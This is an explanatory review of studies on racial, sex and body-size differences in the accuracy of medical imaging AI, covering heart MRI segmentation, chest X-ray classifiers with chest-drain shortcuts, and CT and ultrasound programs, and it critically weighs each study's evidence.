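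The team also made attention maps, which highlight the areas that most influenced a network's decision. In 42% of the test images, the most strongly highlighted area was anatomy outside the heart, such as the fat under the skin. It was the heart itself in only 6%, and an image artefact, a false pattern created during scanning, in another 50%. Some artefacts repeat the layers of skin and fat at regular intervals across the image, so fat could also account for part of that 50%, though the maps cannot show how much.

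### From predicting race to outlining the heart

These results are all about a network that predicts race, so they don't establish that a segmentation network's mistakes come from the same parts of the image. Lee and colleagues looked for a link by training a simple classifier on the numbers that segmentation networks compute halfway through processing an image. The classifier identified race correctly about 95% of the time.

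They call this encoding of race a likely cause of the accuracy gap. But the classifier identified race with 94.9% to 95.1% accuracy whatever the racial mix of its training set, while changing that mix in the segmentation experiments narrowed, closed and even reversed the gap. Since the encoding stayed nearly constant, it can't by itself explain such large changes in the gap.

The encoding may even help once the training data includes both groups, because it could let the network learn a separate rule for each, as in Jones and Glocker's experiments. That would explain why adding Black subjects to the training data improved scores for Black subjects while barely lowering those for White subjects.

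The most direct evidence comes from segmentation networks trained on cropped images. Cropping narrowed the gap between Black and White subjects for every training mix, though significant differences remained, so tissue outside the heart seems to cause part of the gap. This makes sense because a segmentation network uses the surroundings to locate the heart, even though it doesn't have to outline them. Researchers have used a similar cropping test for breast tissue on chest X-rays.

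Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining gap. The hearts may differ slightly, and the cropped images may still show some of the surroundings. Every crop had to be large enough for the biggest heart in the collection, so an image of a small heart included some tissue around it.

### Is it fat?

Cropping removes the fat around the heart along with everything else there, including the lungs, ribs, liver and artefacts. The paper's conclusion that differences in body fat are "a likely cause" therefore needs more support. The evidence on body size is also mixed.

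Average BMI was significantly higher in the Black subjects (28.6) than in the White subjects (26.9). But when the team used regression to test which traits predicted a person's Dice score, BMI was not a significant predictor in either group (p = 0.94 for Black subjects and 0.17 for White subjects).

That is weak evidence against an effect of fat, because the regression was poorly suited to finding one. It included 17 traits, among them height, weight and BMI, for only 42 Black test subjects. Any two of those three determine the third, so the regression could hardly separate their effects. For White subjects, it gave weight a large positive coefficient and BMI a large negative one, a typical sign of this problem. The Dice scores also came from a network trained on equal numbers of Black and White subjects, while any harm from unfamiliar fat should be easiest to see in a network trained mostly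 on White subjects.

A more informative check was to repeat the experiments with subjects matched on BMI as well as age. The accuracy gap remained, so overall body size is unlikely to be the main cause. Fat could still matter, because earlier research found that it is distributed differently in Black and White people with the same BMI. Studies of other kinds of scan offer more direct evidence on BMI and accuracy.

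In the same check, Lee and colleagues report that accuracy in predicting race fell from 95.9% to 55.4% after matching on BMI. This is puzzling because the two groups' BMIs overlap so much that guessing race from BMI alone would be right only about 57% of the time, assuming BMI follows a bell curve in each group. Removing such a weak clue shouldn't bring a nearly perfect classifier close to chance. The figure is also identical to the one for cropped images, so it may be an error or may come from cropped images of the matched subjects. If it is correct, it counts against the fat explanation, because matching almost removed the visible difference between the groups but not the accuracy gap.

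Scan year was the strongest predictor of Dice scores in Black subjects (p < 0.001). By chance, the White subjects had been scanned earlier on average, and small changes in scanning over the years could have altered the artefacts. The team retrained the segmentation networks on subjects matched by scan year and found the same gap, so they dismissed the effect as spurious.

This addresses scan year as a cause of the accuracy gap, but not its effect on the race-prediction results, since the team reports repeating only the segmentation experiments. The race-prediction network focused mainly on artefacts in half the images, so it may have been picking up the scan's date as well as the person's anatomy. Some of the 95.9% could therefore be unrelated to anatomy.

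Later descriptions have dropped much of this uncertainty. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) says the bias has been found to be at least partly due to differences in fat under the skin. The experiments support only the weaker claim that something outside the heart contributes and that fat is a plausible cause. A direct test would measure fat thickness on each scan and check whether it predicts errors among people of the same race.

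### Reducing the gap

Puyol-Antón and colleagues had already tried several remedies in 2021. Filling each training batch with equal numbers of subjects from every racial group raised the mean Dice score for Black subjects from 0.859 to 0.931, but their reported averages imply that the score for White subjects fell from 0.935 to about 0.909. Fine-tuning a separate network for each group gave similar results, but a hospital would need to know each patient's race to use this method.

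They also trained a network on a small set with 87 people from each group. The groups' scores were almost equal, but only because they all fell to about 0.80. The small training set may not be the only reason for the drop, since Lee's networks later did far better with 176 people.

Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *Does a Rising Tide Lift All Boats?*, tested remedies under a more extreme imbalance, with 4,221 White subjects and only 15 Black subjects in training. They compared three methods:

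- Oversampling shows the network the scans of Black subjects more often. For the two groups to appear equally often, each Black subject would have to come up about 280 times as often as each White subject.
- Importance reweighing leaves the frequency alone and makes errors on Black subjects count for more.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) shifts the emphasis during training towards whichever group has the larger error.

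Oversampling worked best, significantly improving accuracy for Black subjects without significantly reducing it for White subjects. The improvement from group DRO was not significant, and reweighing reduced accuracy for Black subjects. Oversampling and reweighing can give the two groups the same total influence, but with 15 Black subjects among more than 4,000, most training batches under reweighing would contain none of them. The rare batch that did would change the model's weights abruptly, which may have made training unstable.

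The team also adapted cropping so that hospitals could use it. The original experiment relied on an expert's outline to find the heart, which a new patient's scan doesn't have, so they added a step that locates the heart automatically. Cropping improved accuracy for both groups and narrowed the gap, and combining it with oversampling narrowed the gap further, according to King's College London's *Study shows how to mitigate racial bias in AI* (2026). But the combination, which was designed around two groups, widened the gap for Asian subjects.

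The external validation used scans of 84 hospital patients. King's College London reports that all the approaches performed well on them, with no statistically significant racial bias. The network with no remedy had no significant gap on these patients either, and oversampling alone did not improve on that network. The test therefore can't show whether the remedies work outside UK Biobank, although King's College London presents the result as a sign that simple changes to training could make heart imaging fairer. With only 84 patients, the test could also easily have missed a modest gap.

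## Chest X-rays of women and men

Some chest X-ray classifiers are less accurate for women than for men. Breast tissue doesn't explain the results well, though it seemed an obvious reason. Researchers could test this explanation more directly than the similar one about fat in heart scans, which rests on indirect evidence.

### Changing the share of women in training

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained networks to detect 14 chest diseases on X-rays from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection of 112,120 images of 30,805 patients (*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, 2020). Women's images made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training data. The team gave men and women the same number of cases of each disease, repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data, and measured AUROC separately for each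 sex.

AUROC was lower for whichever sex was missing from training. When only a quarter of the training images came from one sex, average AUROC across all diseases for that sex was still significantly lower than after training on equal numbers of images from women and men. But networks trained on this balanced set did about as well for women as networks trained only on women, and about as well for men as networks trained only on men. The results were similar for three network designs and for a second collection, CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital in California.

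Balanced training therefore helps, but it didn't make the networks perform equally well on women and men. Ferrante and Echeveste point out that even networks trained only on women did worse on women than on men for some diseases, including pneumothorax.

### Cropping out the breasts

Breast tissue lies over the lower lungs and absorbs some of the X-rays, so the lung behind it is underexposed. Both classifiers and radiologists can miss an abnormality hidden by the shadow or mistake the shadow for one. If this were the main cause of the difference in classifier accuracy between women and men, a gap would remain whatever the mix of women and men in the training data.

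Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, used the NIH and CheXpert images to test whether physical differences between women and men explain gender bias in chest X-ray classifiers. Some patients had up to 184 X-rays, so the team kept one per patient, preferring an image labelled with the disease. They trained a separate classifier for each disease on training sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% women, with ten random splits. Every test set was half women and half men.

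Six diseases appear in both collections. For most combinations of disease and collection, classifiers did not always perform better on the sex that dominated their training data, so the training mix alone cannot explain the gaps. For pneumothorax, AUROC in the NIH images was higher for men at every training mix, while in the CheXpert images the pattern was reversed. Breast tissue alone cannot explain this change in direction, because women have it at both hospitals.

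Weng and colleagues also trained pneumothorax classifiers on one collection and tested them on the other. The classifiers showed a large gap between women and men only when tested on NIH images, regardless of which collection they were trained on. This suggests that the problem lies more in the NIH images or their labels than in what the classifiers had learned.

Finally, the team cut off the lower two fifths of every image to remove the breasts. AUROC fell slightly for both sexes and the gap between them remained, so the breast shadow over the lower lungs is unlikely to be the main cause. Cropping did narrow the racial gap on heart scans, so the method can reveal an influence from surrounding tissue.

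Cropping has limits as a test, though. Bodies differ, so a cut at a fixed height may leave some breast tissue in the image. Exposure settings and contrast adjustments can apply to the whole image, so dense tissue low in the chest could change how the upper lungs look, and cropping would not undo that. Cropping also removes the lung bases, so it can't show how well a classifier would read them without a breast shadow. Other physical differences remain, such as the size and shape of the chest.

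Other studies don't agree on which sex is at a disadvantage. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, found a higher average AUROC for men than for women in CheXpert (0.853 against 0.798), in the NIH images (0.933 against 0.901) and in PadChest, a Spanish collection (0.958 against 0.913). They link this to the larger number of men in the data, but women were a slight majority in their PadChest images.

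*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports the opposite for pneumothorax, with AUROC generally higher for women. *CLARiTy* (2025) describes a newer model whose average AUROC on the official NIH test set was almost the same for men (0.809) and women (0.806). The averages cover different sets of diseases and could hide gaps in individual ones. Still, a fixed anatomical disadvantage should produce more consistent results.

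### Chest drains as a shortcut

Doctors usually treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets out the air trapped around the lung. A classifier can score well by recognising the tube instead of the disease. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which AUROC was 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without. Detection matters most for patients without drains, because many of them have not been treated yet.

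Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, linked this shortcut to the gap between men and women. They grouped X-rays into clusters using the numbers the network computes just before its final score. Drains stood out as a common feature of the clusters with the worst errors.

According to the paper, drains were more common than average in the worst cluster of pneumothorax patients and less common in the worst cluster of other patients, the opposite of what would happen if the classifier used drains as a shortcut. This is probably a wording mistake, because the classifier gave higher scores to images with drains in both collections and both sexes, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

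Drains were not equally common in men and women:

| Images | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

These differences in who had a chest tube could explain why the performance gap between women and men changes direction between the two datasets. In the NIH images, a larger share of men than women with a pneumothorax had a tube, which makes the condition easier to detect in men. In CheXpert, a larger share of men than women without a pneumothorax had one, which makes false positives more likely in men.

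The possible size of the effect is easy to estimate for a crude classifier that looks only for a drain:

AUROC = 0.5 + (drain rate with pneumothorax − drain rate without) / 2.

In CheXpert, this formula gives 0.68 for women and 0.64 for men. If drains were equally common in men and women without a pneumothorax in the NIH dataset, the formula would give a value about 0.03 higher for men. Weng and colleagues found differences in the same directions.

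Olesen and colleagues then tested the explanation on CheXpert. With drains at their natural frequency in each sex, AUROC differed significantly between men and women (p < 0.001). When the team made drains equally common in both sexes, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). This evidence is stronger than any offered for breast tissue, but it comes from only 972 images with drain labels, and the test could have missed a small remaining gap. The clusters also differed in the patients' other diseases.

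The test did not cover the NIH images, where women had been at a disadvantage, because NIH patients without a pneumothorax had no drain labels. Pedersen and colleagues later used labels that a program had generated for those patients. Their classifier, built on the pretrained network MedCLIP, had an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, with no notable difference between men and women. But they inspected five of the images and found that the program had missed a drain in three, so the true effect of drains may be larger.

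Olesen and colleagues found a similar shortcut for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. Among patients without it, heart-monitor cables appeared in 95% of the images they checked from the worst cluster and 10% of those from the best. Among patients with it, the figures were 50% and 99%. They suggest that this shortcut also explains the sex gap for atelectasis, but don't report how often the cables appeared in women and in men.

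### Disease mix and wrong labels

Men and women at a hospital may also differ in what is wrong with them. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) reports that among hospital inpatients in MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston, 28.8% of men's images and 31.5% of women's had the label "no finding". The difference is small, and Larrazabal and colleagues had already given both sexes equal numbers of cases. But the severity of those cases may still have differed between the sexes, and advanced disease is usually easier to see.

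There is more evidence on differences in disease mix by race than by sex. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, studied MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. In MIMIC-CXR, which comes from Boston, 27% of White patients' X-rays and 16% of Black patients' were labeled as showing fluid around the lungs, and the Black patients were younger on average. When the team resampled the test sets to correct for these differences, the gaps in error rates shrank but did not disappear.

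Label errors are another possible cause. Programs produced most of the labels by searching the text of radiologists' reports, and such a program can interpret "no change from previous" as "no finding" even if the earlier X-ray showed disease. Weng and colleagues found that AUROC rose when they chose a diseased image for each patient instead of a random one, especially in the NIH collection. They take this as a sign that many images labelled healthy show disease.

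Rafferty and colleagues had two radiologists check the labels on 120 images from CheXpert and 120 from MIMIC-CXR. The radiologists agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels overall, and with 20% to 40% of those for pneumothorax. Some of that disagreement arises because a pneumothorax can be hard to see on a single frontal image. But in CheXpert, the original report supported the radiologists' reading over the label in 64 of the 70 disputed cases.

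Errors on this scale make any AUROC from these collections doubtful. But they could explain a gap between men and women only if they were more common, or of a different kind, in one sex, and neither study measured that.

### Equal ranking with unequal error rates

The gaps between men and women described so far are in AUROC, which depends only on how the classifier ranks patients. Two groups with equal AUROC can still have different error rates at a shared threshold. In this invented example, each woman's score is 20 points below the corresponding man's, and the classifier flags every score above 45.

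| | Scores with the disease | Scores without it | AUROC | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 90, 80, 70, 50 | 60, 55, 30, 20 | 0.875 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Women | 70, 60, 50, 30 | 40, 35, 10, 0 | 0.875 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom the classifier flags. In each sex, the classifier scores the sick patient higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, so the AUROC is the same. But it misses one sick woman and no sick men, and all its false positives are men.

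Glocker and colleagues had seen this pattern between race groups. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) had also seen it in *meval*, where they tested one model on 1,757 Boston X-rays. The model's specificity for "no finding" differed significantly between race groups, but its AUROC did not.

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues checked whether the pattern holds more widely. They used nine public encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. On each encoder's output, they trained a simple classifier for each of 13 findings, including pneumothorax, pneumonia, an enlarged heart and fractures. Each of the resulting 117 models had a single threshold for everyone, chosen to catch 80% of positive cases in a validation set.

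They compared men and women within five collections, though not every collection had labels for all 13 findings. The table shows how many models had a statistically significant difference between the sexes.

| Collection | Models tested | Difference in AUROC | Difference in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 117 | 0 | 93 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 117 | 0 | 55 |
| NIH (Maryland) | 54 | 0 | 0 |
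| PadChest (Spain) | 54 | 8 | 46 |
| VinDr-CXR (two hospitals) | 90 | 0 | 36 |

The sex with fewer false alarms usually also had lower sensitivity. This was true of 102 of the 117 models in Boston and 87 at Stanford, compared with about 59 expected if the two were unrelated. A shift in scores would produce this pattern, as in the example above. Seven of the eight exceptions in PadChest were models that detect an enlarged heart, which were better at ranking women's images than men's.

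Race was recorded only in Boston and at Stanford, and no model's AUROC differed significantly by race at either hospital. The false positive rate differed significantly by race in 107 models in Boston, where the median gap between the highest and lowest group was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At Stanford it differed in 54 models, with a median gap of 6. When the team pooled patients from different hospitals, AUROC differed significantly by race in 40 models, which suggests that some apparent differences between groups are differences between hospitals.

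The lack of significant AUROC differences does not mean that ranking was equally accurate across groups. In Boston, the median AUROC difference between races was 0.060, but a difference typically had to exceed 0.082 to be significant, even before correction for multiple tests. As a check, Lotfinia and colleagues assembled groups at random and added noise to one group's scores. The noise produced a median AUROC difference of 0.042, but the test detected a difference only 25% of the time. The comparison between sexes is more precise because the groups are larger, but it could still miss a gap of two or three points.

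The contrast between false positive rates and AUROC is probably still real. In Boston, the median race difference in false positive rate was about three times what chance would produce, compared with only 1.3 times for AUROC. The study is less informative about networks like those of Larrazabal and Weng, whose teams trained the whole network, because Lotfinia and colleagues left the encoders unchanged and trained only the final step.

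### What a new threshold would change

Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals look at the threshold for each group before retraining a model, but they did not test any new thresholds. In the invented example, lowering the women's threshold from 45 to 25 would catch the missed woman but add two false alarms, giving both sexes the same error rates. Lowering the threshold to 25 for everyone would also add a false alarm among the men without catching any more disease in them.

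Real scores rarely differ by such a neat shift, so a new threshold might equalise sensitivity but leave the false positive rates unequal. The new threshold also has to work on new patients, which was a problem when a hospital adjusted thresholds for children.

Lower scores for one sex may be correct. If a disease is rarer in women at a hospital, a woman may need stronger signs of it to have the same probability of disease as a man. Equalising sensitivity would then mean flagging women at a lower probability than men. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, cite proofs that when disease rates differ between groups, a classifier that gives accurate probabilities in each group generally cannot also have average scores that match across groups for both sick and healthy patients.

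Using a separate threshold for each sex is also a poor remedy for the drain shortcut. In CheXpert, drains were equally common in men and women with a pneumothorax, but among patients without a pneumothorax they were more common in men. A classifier that relied on drains would therefore produce more false alarms in men than in women, with about the same sensitivity for both. Raising the threshold for men would reduce those false alarms, but the classifier would then miss more men with a pneumothorax.

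Kina and Petersen adjusted scores by whether the X-ray showed a drain, not by sex. They deliberately trained a network on CheXpert images in which drains and pneumothorax usually appeared together. On test images where relying on drains gave the wrong answer, the network's AUROC was 0.23, far worse than guessing. Recalibrating the scores separately for images with and without drains raised this to 0.73 without retraining, so the network must also have learned some real signs of disease.

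AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.73 on images where relying on the drain would give the right answer, because the shortcut no longer helped. The test sets were small. A hospital using this method would also need to know whether each new X-ray shows a drain.

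## Very lean and very heavy patients in CT and ultrasound

Body fat was only a suspected cause of errors on heart MRI, but other studies compare lean and heavy patients more directly, usually by body mass index (BMI). BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A BMI under 18.5 counts as underweight, 25 or more as overweight and 30 or more as obese. Some programs do worse on heavy patients and others on lean ones, depending on the type of scan and what the program has to find.

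### What fat does to an image

An ultrasound probe sends sound into the body and builds an image from the echoes. Fat absorbs and scatters some of the sound on the way in and again on the way out. A common rule of thumb for soft tissue is a loss of 0.5 decibels per centimetre for each megahertz of frequency. At 3 megahertz, 4 extra centimetres of tissue lengthen the round trip by 8 centimetres, so the extra loss is

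0.5 × 3 × 8 = 12 decibels,

which leaves about a sixteenth of the echo's power. The machine can amplify a weak echo, but it amplifies the noise too.

A CT scanner measures how many X-rays pass through the body from many angles. About 4 centimetres of fat stops half of them, so 8 extra centimetres lets through only a quarter as many. This makes the image about twice as noisy, because noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the count. Scanners usually offset part of the added noise by giving heavier patients a higher dose.

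Fat marks the edges of organs on CT, so in a very thin person loops of bowel may lie against each other with no visible edge between them.

### Finding organs after an injury

After a serious injury, doctors often use ultrasound to look for blood in the abdomen. Blood collects in the gaps beside certain organs, so the doctor has to find all of those organs first. In *Development of a deep learning model to automatically localize anatomic landmarks*, Schnittke, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find them. They used videos from 218 adults and kept the videos from 40 of them for testing.

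The network's sensitivity for organs was 72% in patients with a BMI of 30 or more (95% confidence interval 66% to 78%) and 81% in patients with a lower BMI (78% to 84%). Specificity was no worse in the higher-BMI group, so the network's additional errors there were missed organs rather than false detections.

Schnittke and colleagues suggest that the training data had too few heavy patients, that fat weakened the sound, or both. The first explanation doesn't fit their data well. Of the 206 patients with a known BMI, 76 were at 30 or above, more than in either the under-25 or the 25-to-30 group, and the team balanced BMI across the training and test sets. But BMI varied more among the test patients (standard deviation 10.6) than among the training patients (6.8), so a few test patients may have been far heavier than almost anyone in training.

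Weak echoes are probably not the whole explanation either. Trained annotators drew the reference boxes on the same images, so an organ too faint for them to see would not normally count as a miss. The network missed organs that people could still see, and more training on such images might help it detect some of them.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Each test patient contributed about ten videos, so the 124 videos in the heavier group came from perhaps a dozen people. If the confidence intervals treat every video as independent, they are too narrow.

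Varying the share of heavy patients in training, as Lee's group did with race, would help separate the two causes. If sensitivity kept rising with that share, the main problem would be the shortage of heavy patients in training. If it levelled off below the figure for lighter patients, the images would probably lack the necessary information. Researchers could also artificially weaken the echoes in lean patients' recordings, which would change the image quality but not the anatomy.

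### Contrast agents in heart ultrasound

Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI*, tested two networks that estimate ejection fraction, EchoNet and PanEcho, on 4,010 heart ultrasound videos of 1,208 patients in Boston. They clustered the videos and looked for clusters with unusually large errors, as Olesen's group did with chest X-rays.

Both networks were less accurate on two kinds of recording. The first used a contrast agent, an injected fluid whose tiny gas bubbles make the blood in the heart stand out. EchoNet's estimates for these recordings were off by an average of 14.8 percentage points, compared with 6.6 overall, and PanEcho's by 8.3, compared with 6.3. EchoNet gave nearly all of them a value between 50% and 70% regardless of the true figure, so it could report a failing heart as normal. The second kind had poor, unclear or possibly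 mislabelled views, and both networks' estimates were off by about 8 points.

Patients with a BMI of 30 or more accounted for 52% of the examinations in the contrast cluster and 29% of those outside it. They accounted for only 19% of the examinations in the poor-view cluster and 31% of those outside it, although weaker echoes would be expected to give heavy patients more poor views. Staff tend to use contrast when they can't see the edges of the heart, so the hardest scans of heavy patients may have ended up in the contrast cluster instead. The data also included only examinations for which staff had managed to measure ejection fraction by hand, which probably left out the worst images.

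If no examination fell into both clusters, the counts imply that 11% of obese patients' examinations and 10% of other patients' were in one of them. Obese patients' examinations were therefore only slightly more likely to be in a problem cluster, but more likely to be in the one where EchoNet did worst. Kabra and colleagues don't report average error by BMI, so the overall effect of weight is unknown.

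EchoNet's 7,465 training videos included no contrast scans, so the obvious gap in its training data was in the type of recording, not the type of body. PanEcho was trained on almost a million videos, which probably included some contrast scans, and it performed much better on them, although the two networks differ in other ways.

Comparing recordings of the same patients with and without contrast would keep the body constant. If EchoNet's large errors appeared only with contrast, unfamiliar images would be the cause. If they appeared in both recordings, the patient's build or heart disease would be a more likely cause.

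### Prenatal heart screening

A heavy mother's abdomen can obscure the fetus in the same way. Stokes, Kostamo and colleagues (2026) note in *Impact of Maternal Obesity on Ultrasound Clearance Rates* that a high maternal BMI often limits how well ultrasound shows defects of the fetal heart and spine.

In *AI Enhanced Prenatal Ultrasound Improves Detection of Congenital Heart Defects*, Spiegelman, Lam-Rachlin and colleagues (2026) tested software that marks eight possible signs of a serious heart defect. Fourteen doctors each reviewed 200 examinations from 11 centres, with and without the software. Their overall AUROC rose from 0.825 without it to 0.974 with it. With the software, their AUROC was 0.963 for mothers with a BMI under 25, 0.990 for 25 to 30, 0.979 for 30 to 35 and 0.996 for 35 or more.

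The results in the conference abstract don't establish its conclusion that the software makes up for the effect of maternal weight on the image. According to the abstract, the doctors improved by a similar amount in every BMI group. They also finished at a similar level, so they must have started at a similar level too. These recordings of heavier women therefore don't seem to have been harder to read, even without the software.

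Perhaps the heart was visible enough in the examinations the team collected. In ordinary practice, a heavy patient's scan may lack a usable view, leaving the software nothing to assess. A study could test this by enrolling every patient in turn and counting unusable scans as failures. The four AUROC figures measure how well doctors perform with the software, so they don't show how it performs alone. The abstract also doesn't give the number of women in each BMI group.

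### Lung nodules

More noise on a CT scan might hide small nodules or create false ones. In *Does BMI influence AI and human reader lung nodule detection* (2025), Sourlos and colleagues compared scans from two groups of 176 people at opposite ends of the BMI range in Lifelines, a large Dutch health study. The heaviest group had an average BMI of 39.8 and the leanest 18.7.

| | Heaviest group | Leanest group | p |
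|---|---|---|---|
| AI sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Human sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| AI false alarms per scan | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.005 |
| Human false alarms per scan | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The difference in sensitivity could be due to chance, but with only 131 and 136 nodules the study could not rule out a sizeable effect. For the AI, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 15 percentage points lower sensitivity in heavy patients to 5 points higher. Noise may also have hidden some nodules from both the AI and the human reader. Those nodules would not have been counted, making sensitivity in heavy patients look better than it was.

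The clearer result is that the AI raised almost twice as many false alarms in lean patients as in heavy ones. Noise can't explain this, because the heavy patients' scans were noisier. The AI may have been trained on too few lean patients, but the human reader also raised more false alarms in them, although that difference was not significant. Lean people's lungs may contain more things that look like nodules.

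Emphysema, a smoking-related disease that destroys lung tissue, is one possible explanation. In *Effect of emphysema on AI software and human reader performance* (2024), the AI raised more false alarms per scan in people with emphysema than in people without it, but its sensitivity was similar in both groups. Sourlos and colleagues point out that emphysema distorts the lung and often comes with scars, which a program can mistake for nodules. Emphysema is more common in lean smokers, but the BMI study's published summary doesn't report false alarms separately for people with and without the disease.

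Comparing lean and heavy people without emphysema would show whether the difference remains. To measure the effect of noise separately, researchers could add simulated noise to the lean group's scans until they were as noisy as the heavy group's, then rerun the software.

### Lung cancer risk and emphysema

The Sybil network estimates a person's risk of lung cancer from a whole chest CT. In *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025) tested its first-year risk estimates on 5,911 scans of 3,492 current and former smokers in a US screening trial. They compared Sybil with Venkadesh21, a network that examines only a small block of the scan around each nodule, and PanCan2b, a formula that uses factors such as the patient's age and sex and the nodule's size.

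The table shows AUROC for each model, followed by specificity at a threshold that catches 90% of cancers overall.

| Model | AUROC, BMI under 25 | AUROC, BMI 25 or more | Specificity, BMI under 25 | Specificity, BMI 25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sybil | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Venkadesh21 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| PanCan2b | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

All three models raised more false alarms in the leaner group (BMI under 25). Sybil raised 54 per 100 people without cancer in that group, compared with 47 in the heavier group. The difference in Sybil's AUROC between the groups was borderline (p = 0.05), and Gaur and colleagues treat it as non-significant. Most people in the leaner group were of normal weight, so the results provide little evidence about very thin patients.

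Emphysema was visible on 47% of the leaner group's scans and 32% of the heavier group's, and Sybil was significantly less accurate when it was present. Among scans with emphysema, Sybil's AUROC was 0.78 for the leaner group and 0.81 for the heavier group (p = 0.44), which narrowed the gap from 5 points to 3. The gap was no longer significant, partly because the sample was smaller. Only 264 of the 581 scans with cancer also showed emphysema. Emphysema probably explains some of Sybil's gap, but the estimates are too imprecise to say how much.

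Height may matter too. Sybil's AUROC was 0.87 for people up to 68 inches (173 cm) tall and 0.80 for taller people, but it did not differ between people above and below 180 pounds (82 kg). A tall person has a lower BMI than a short person of the same weight, so some of the apparent effect of leanness could be an effect of height. Sybil's AUROC was also lower for men (0.81) than for women (0.88), and most of the taller people were men. Comparing lean and heavy people of the same sex and similar height, with and without emphysema, would separate these factors better.

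Scarce training data and poor image quality don't seem to explain Sybil's gap well. The emphysema figures imply that about a third of the scans came from people with a BMI under 25, and Sybil was trained on scans from the same trial. Leaner people's scans should also be less noisy.

PanCan2b never processes the image itself, yet it had the largest AUROC gap, and that gap did not shrink among people with emphysema (0.68 against 0.80). Cancer may therefore be harder to tell from harmless nodules in lean smokers, whatever the method. Several studies have also linked a low BMI to a higher risk of lung cancer, so somewhat higher scores for lean people are not necessarily a mistake.

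### Outlining fat and muscle

Fat helps when the task is to draw boundaries. In *FocusedON-BC*, Rubio-García, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) tested a program that outlines fat and muscle on abdominal CT scans, which can help doctors look for malnutrition and muscle loss. ARTIS Development, which makes the program, took part in the study. The team trained the program on nine tenths of the 518 patients and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every patient had been in a test set. The table gives the average Dice scores for the 254 patients whose BMI was known.

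| BMI | Patients | Fat around the organs | Fat under the skin | Muscle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18.5 | 21 | 0.921 | 0.966 | 0.960 |
| 18.5 to 25 | 101 | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.969 |
| 25 to 30 | 88 | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.971 |
| Over 30 | 44 | 0.974 | 0.989 | 0.972 |

The abstract's claim that performance is independent of BMI is roughly true for muscle but not for the fat around the organs. For that fat, 33 patients had a score below 0.90, and none was known to be obese. The lowest score, 0.76, was for a patient with a BMI of 12.7.

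Underweight patients were the rarest group, which may explain some of the errors but not the whole pattern, because the program did better on obese patients than on patients of normal weight, who were more than twice as numerous. Rubio-García and colleagues attribute the errors to low contrast where thin patients' bowel loops meet the small amount of fat between them, which would make thin patients' images less informative than those of heavier patients in this case.

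Thin people also have so little fat to outline that small errors have a large effect on both Dice and percentage error. In a separate test on 70 patients, the largest percentage error at the standard level of the spine was 56%, in a patient with a BMI of 17.6. That patient had only 7.4 square centimetres of fat around the organs on the slice, and the program was wrong by 4.1 square centimetres. The average error at that level was larger in area, at 5.2 square centimetres, but was only about 7% because most patients had much more fat.

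Reporting the distance between the program's boundary and the expert's for each BMI group would show how much of the decline comes from the metric. Training on equal numbers of patients from each group would then test whether scarce training data contributes. If the program still placed boundaries less accurately in underweight patients, poor contrast would be the most likely reason.

### Body shape as the sign of disease

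In the studies described so far, body size made it harder to detect something else, but in malnutrition the shape of the body is itself the evidence. For *Severe acute malnutrition morphological patterns in children under five* (2021), Medialdea, Bogin and colleagues photographed 240 Senegalese children aged 6 to 59 months from the front. Half had severe acute malnutrition and half were well nourished, and each half had equal numbers of girls and boys, and of children under and over 24 months.

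The team placed points along the outline of each child's body, then shifted, rotated and scaled the outlines to line them up, leaving only differences in shape. They also removed the changes in shape that normally go with growth in size. They then used a statistical classifier, not a neural network, to find the combination of point positions that best separated the two groups, and tested it on children whose data had not been used to fit it.

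Toddlers' limbs become longer and thinner as they grow, so thin limbs can mean malnutrition at one age and normal development at another. Sex also affects body shape, but less than age does. The table shows the percentage of children that the classifier put in the right group. Guessing would get 50% right.

| Children | Whole body | Left arm only |
|---|---|---|
| All 240 together | 50.8% | 90.4% |
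| Under 24 months | 89.2% | 88.3% |
| Over 24 months | 92.5% | 95.8% |
| Girls | 75.0% | 92.5% |
| Boys | 75.0% | 83.3% |

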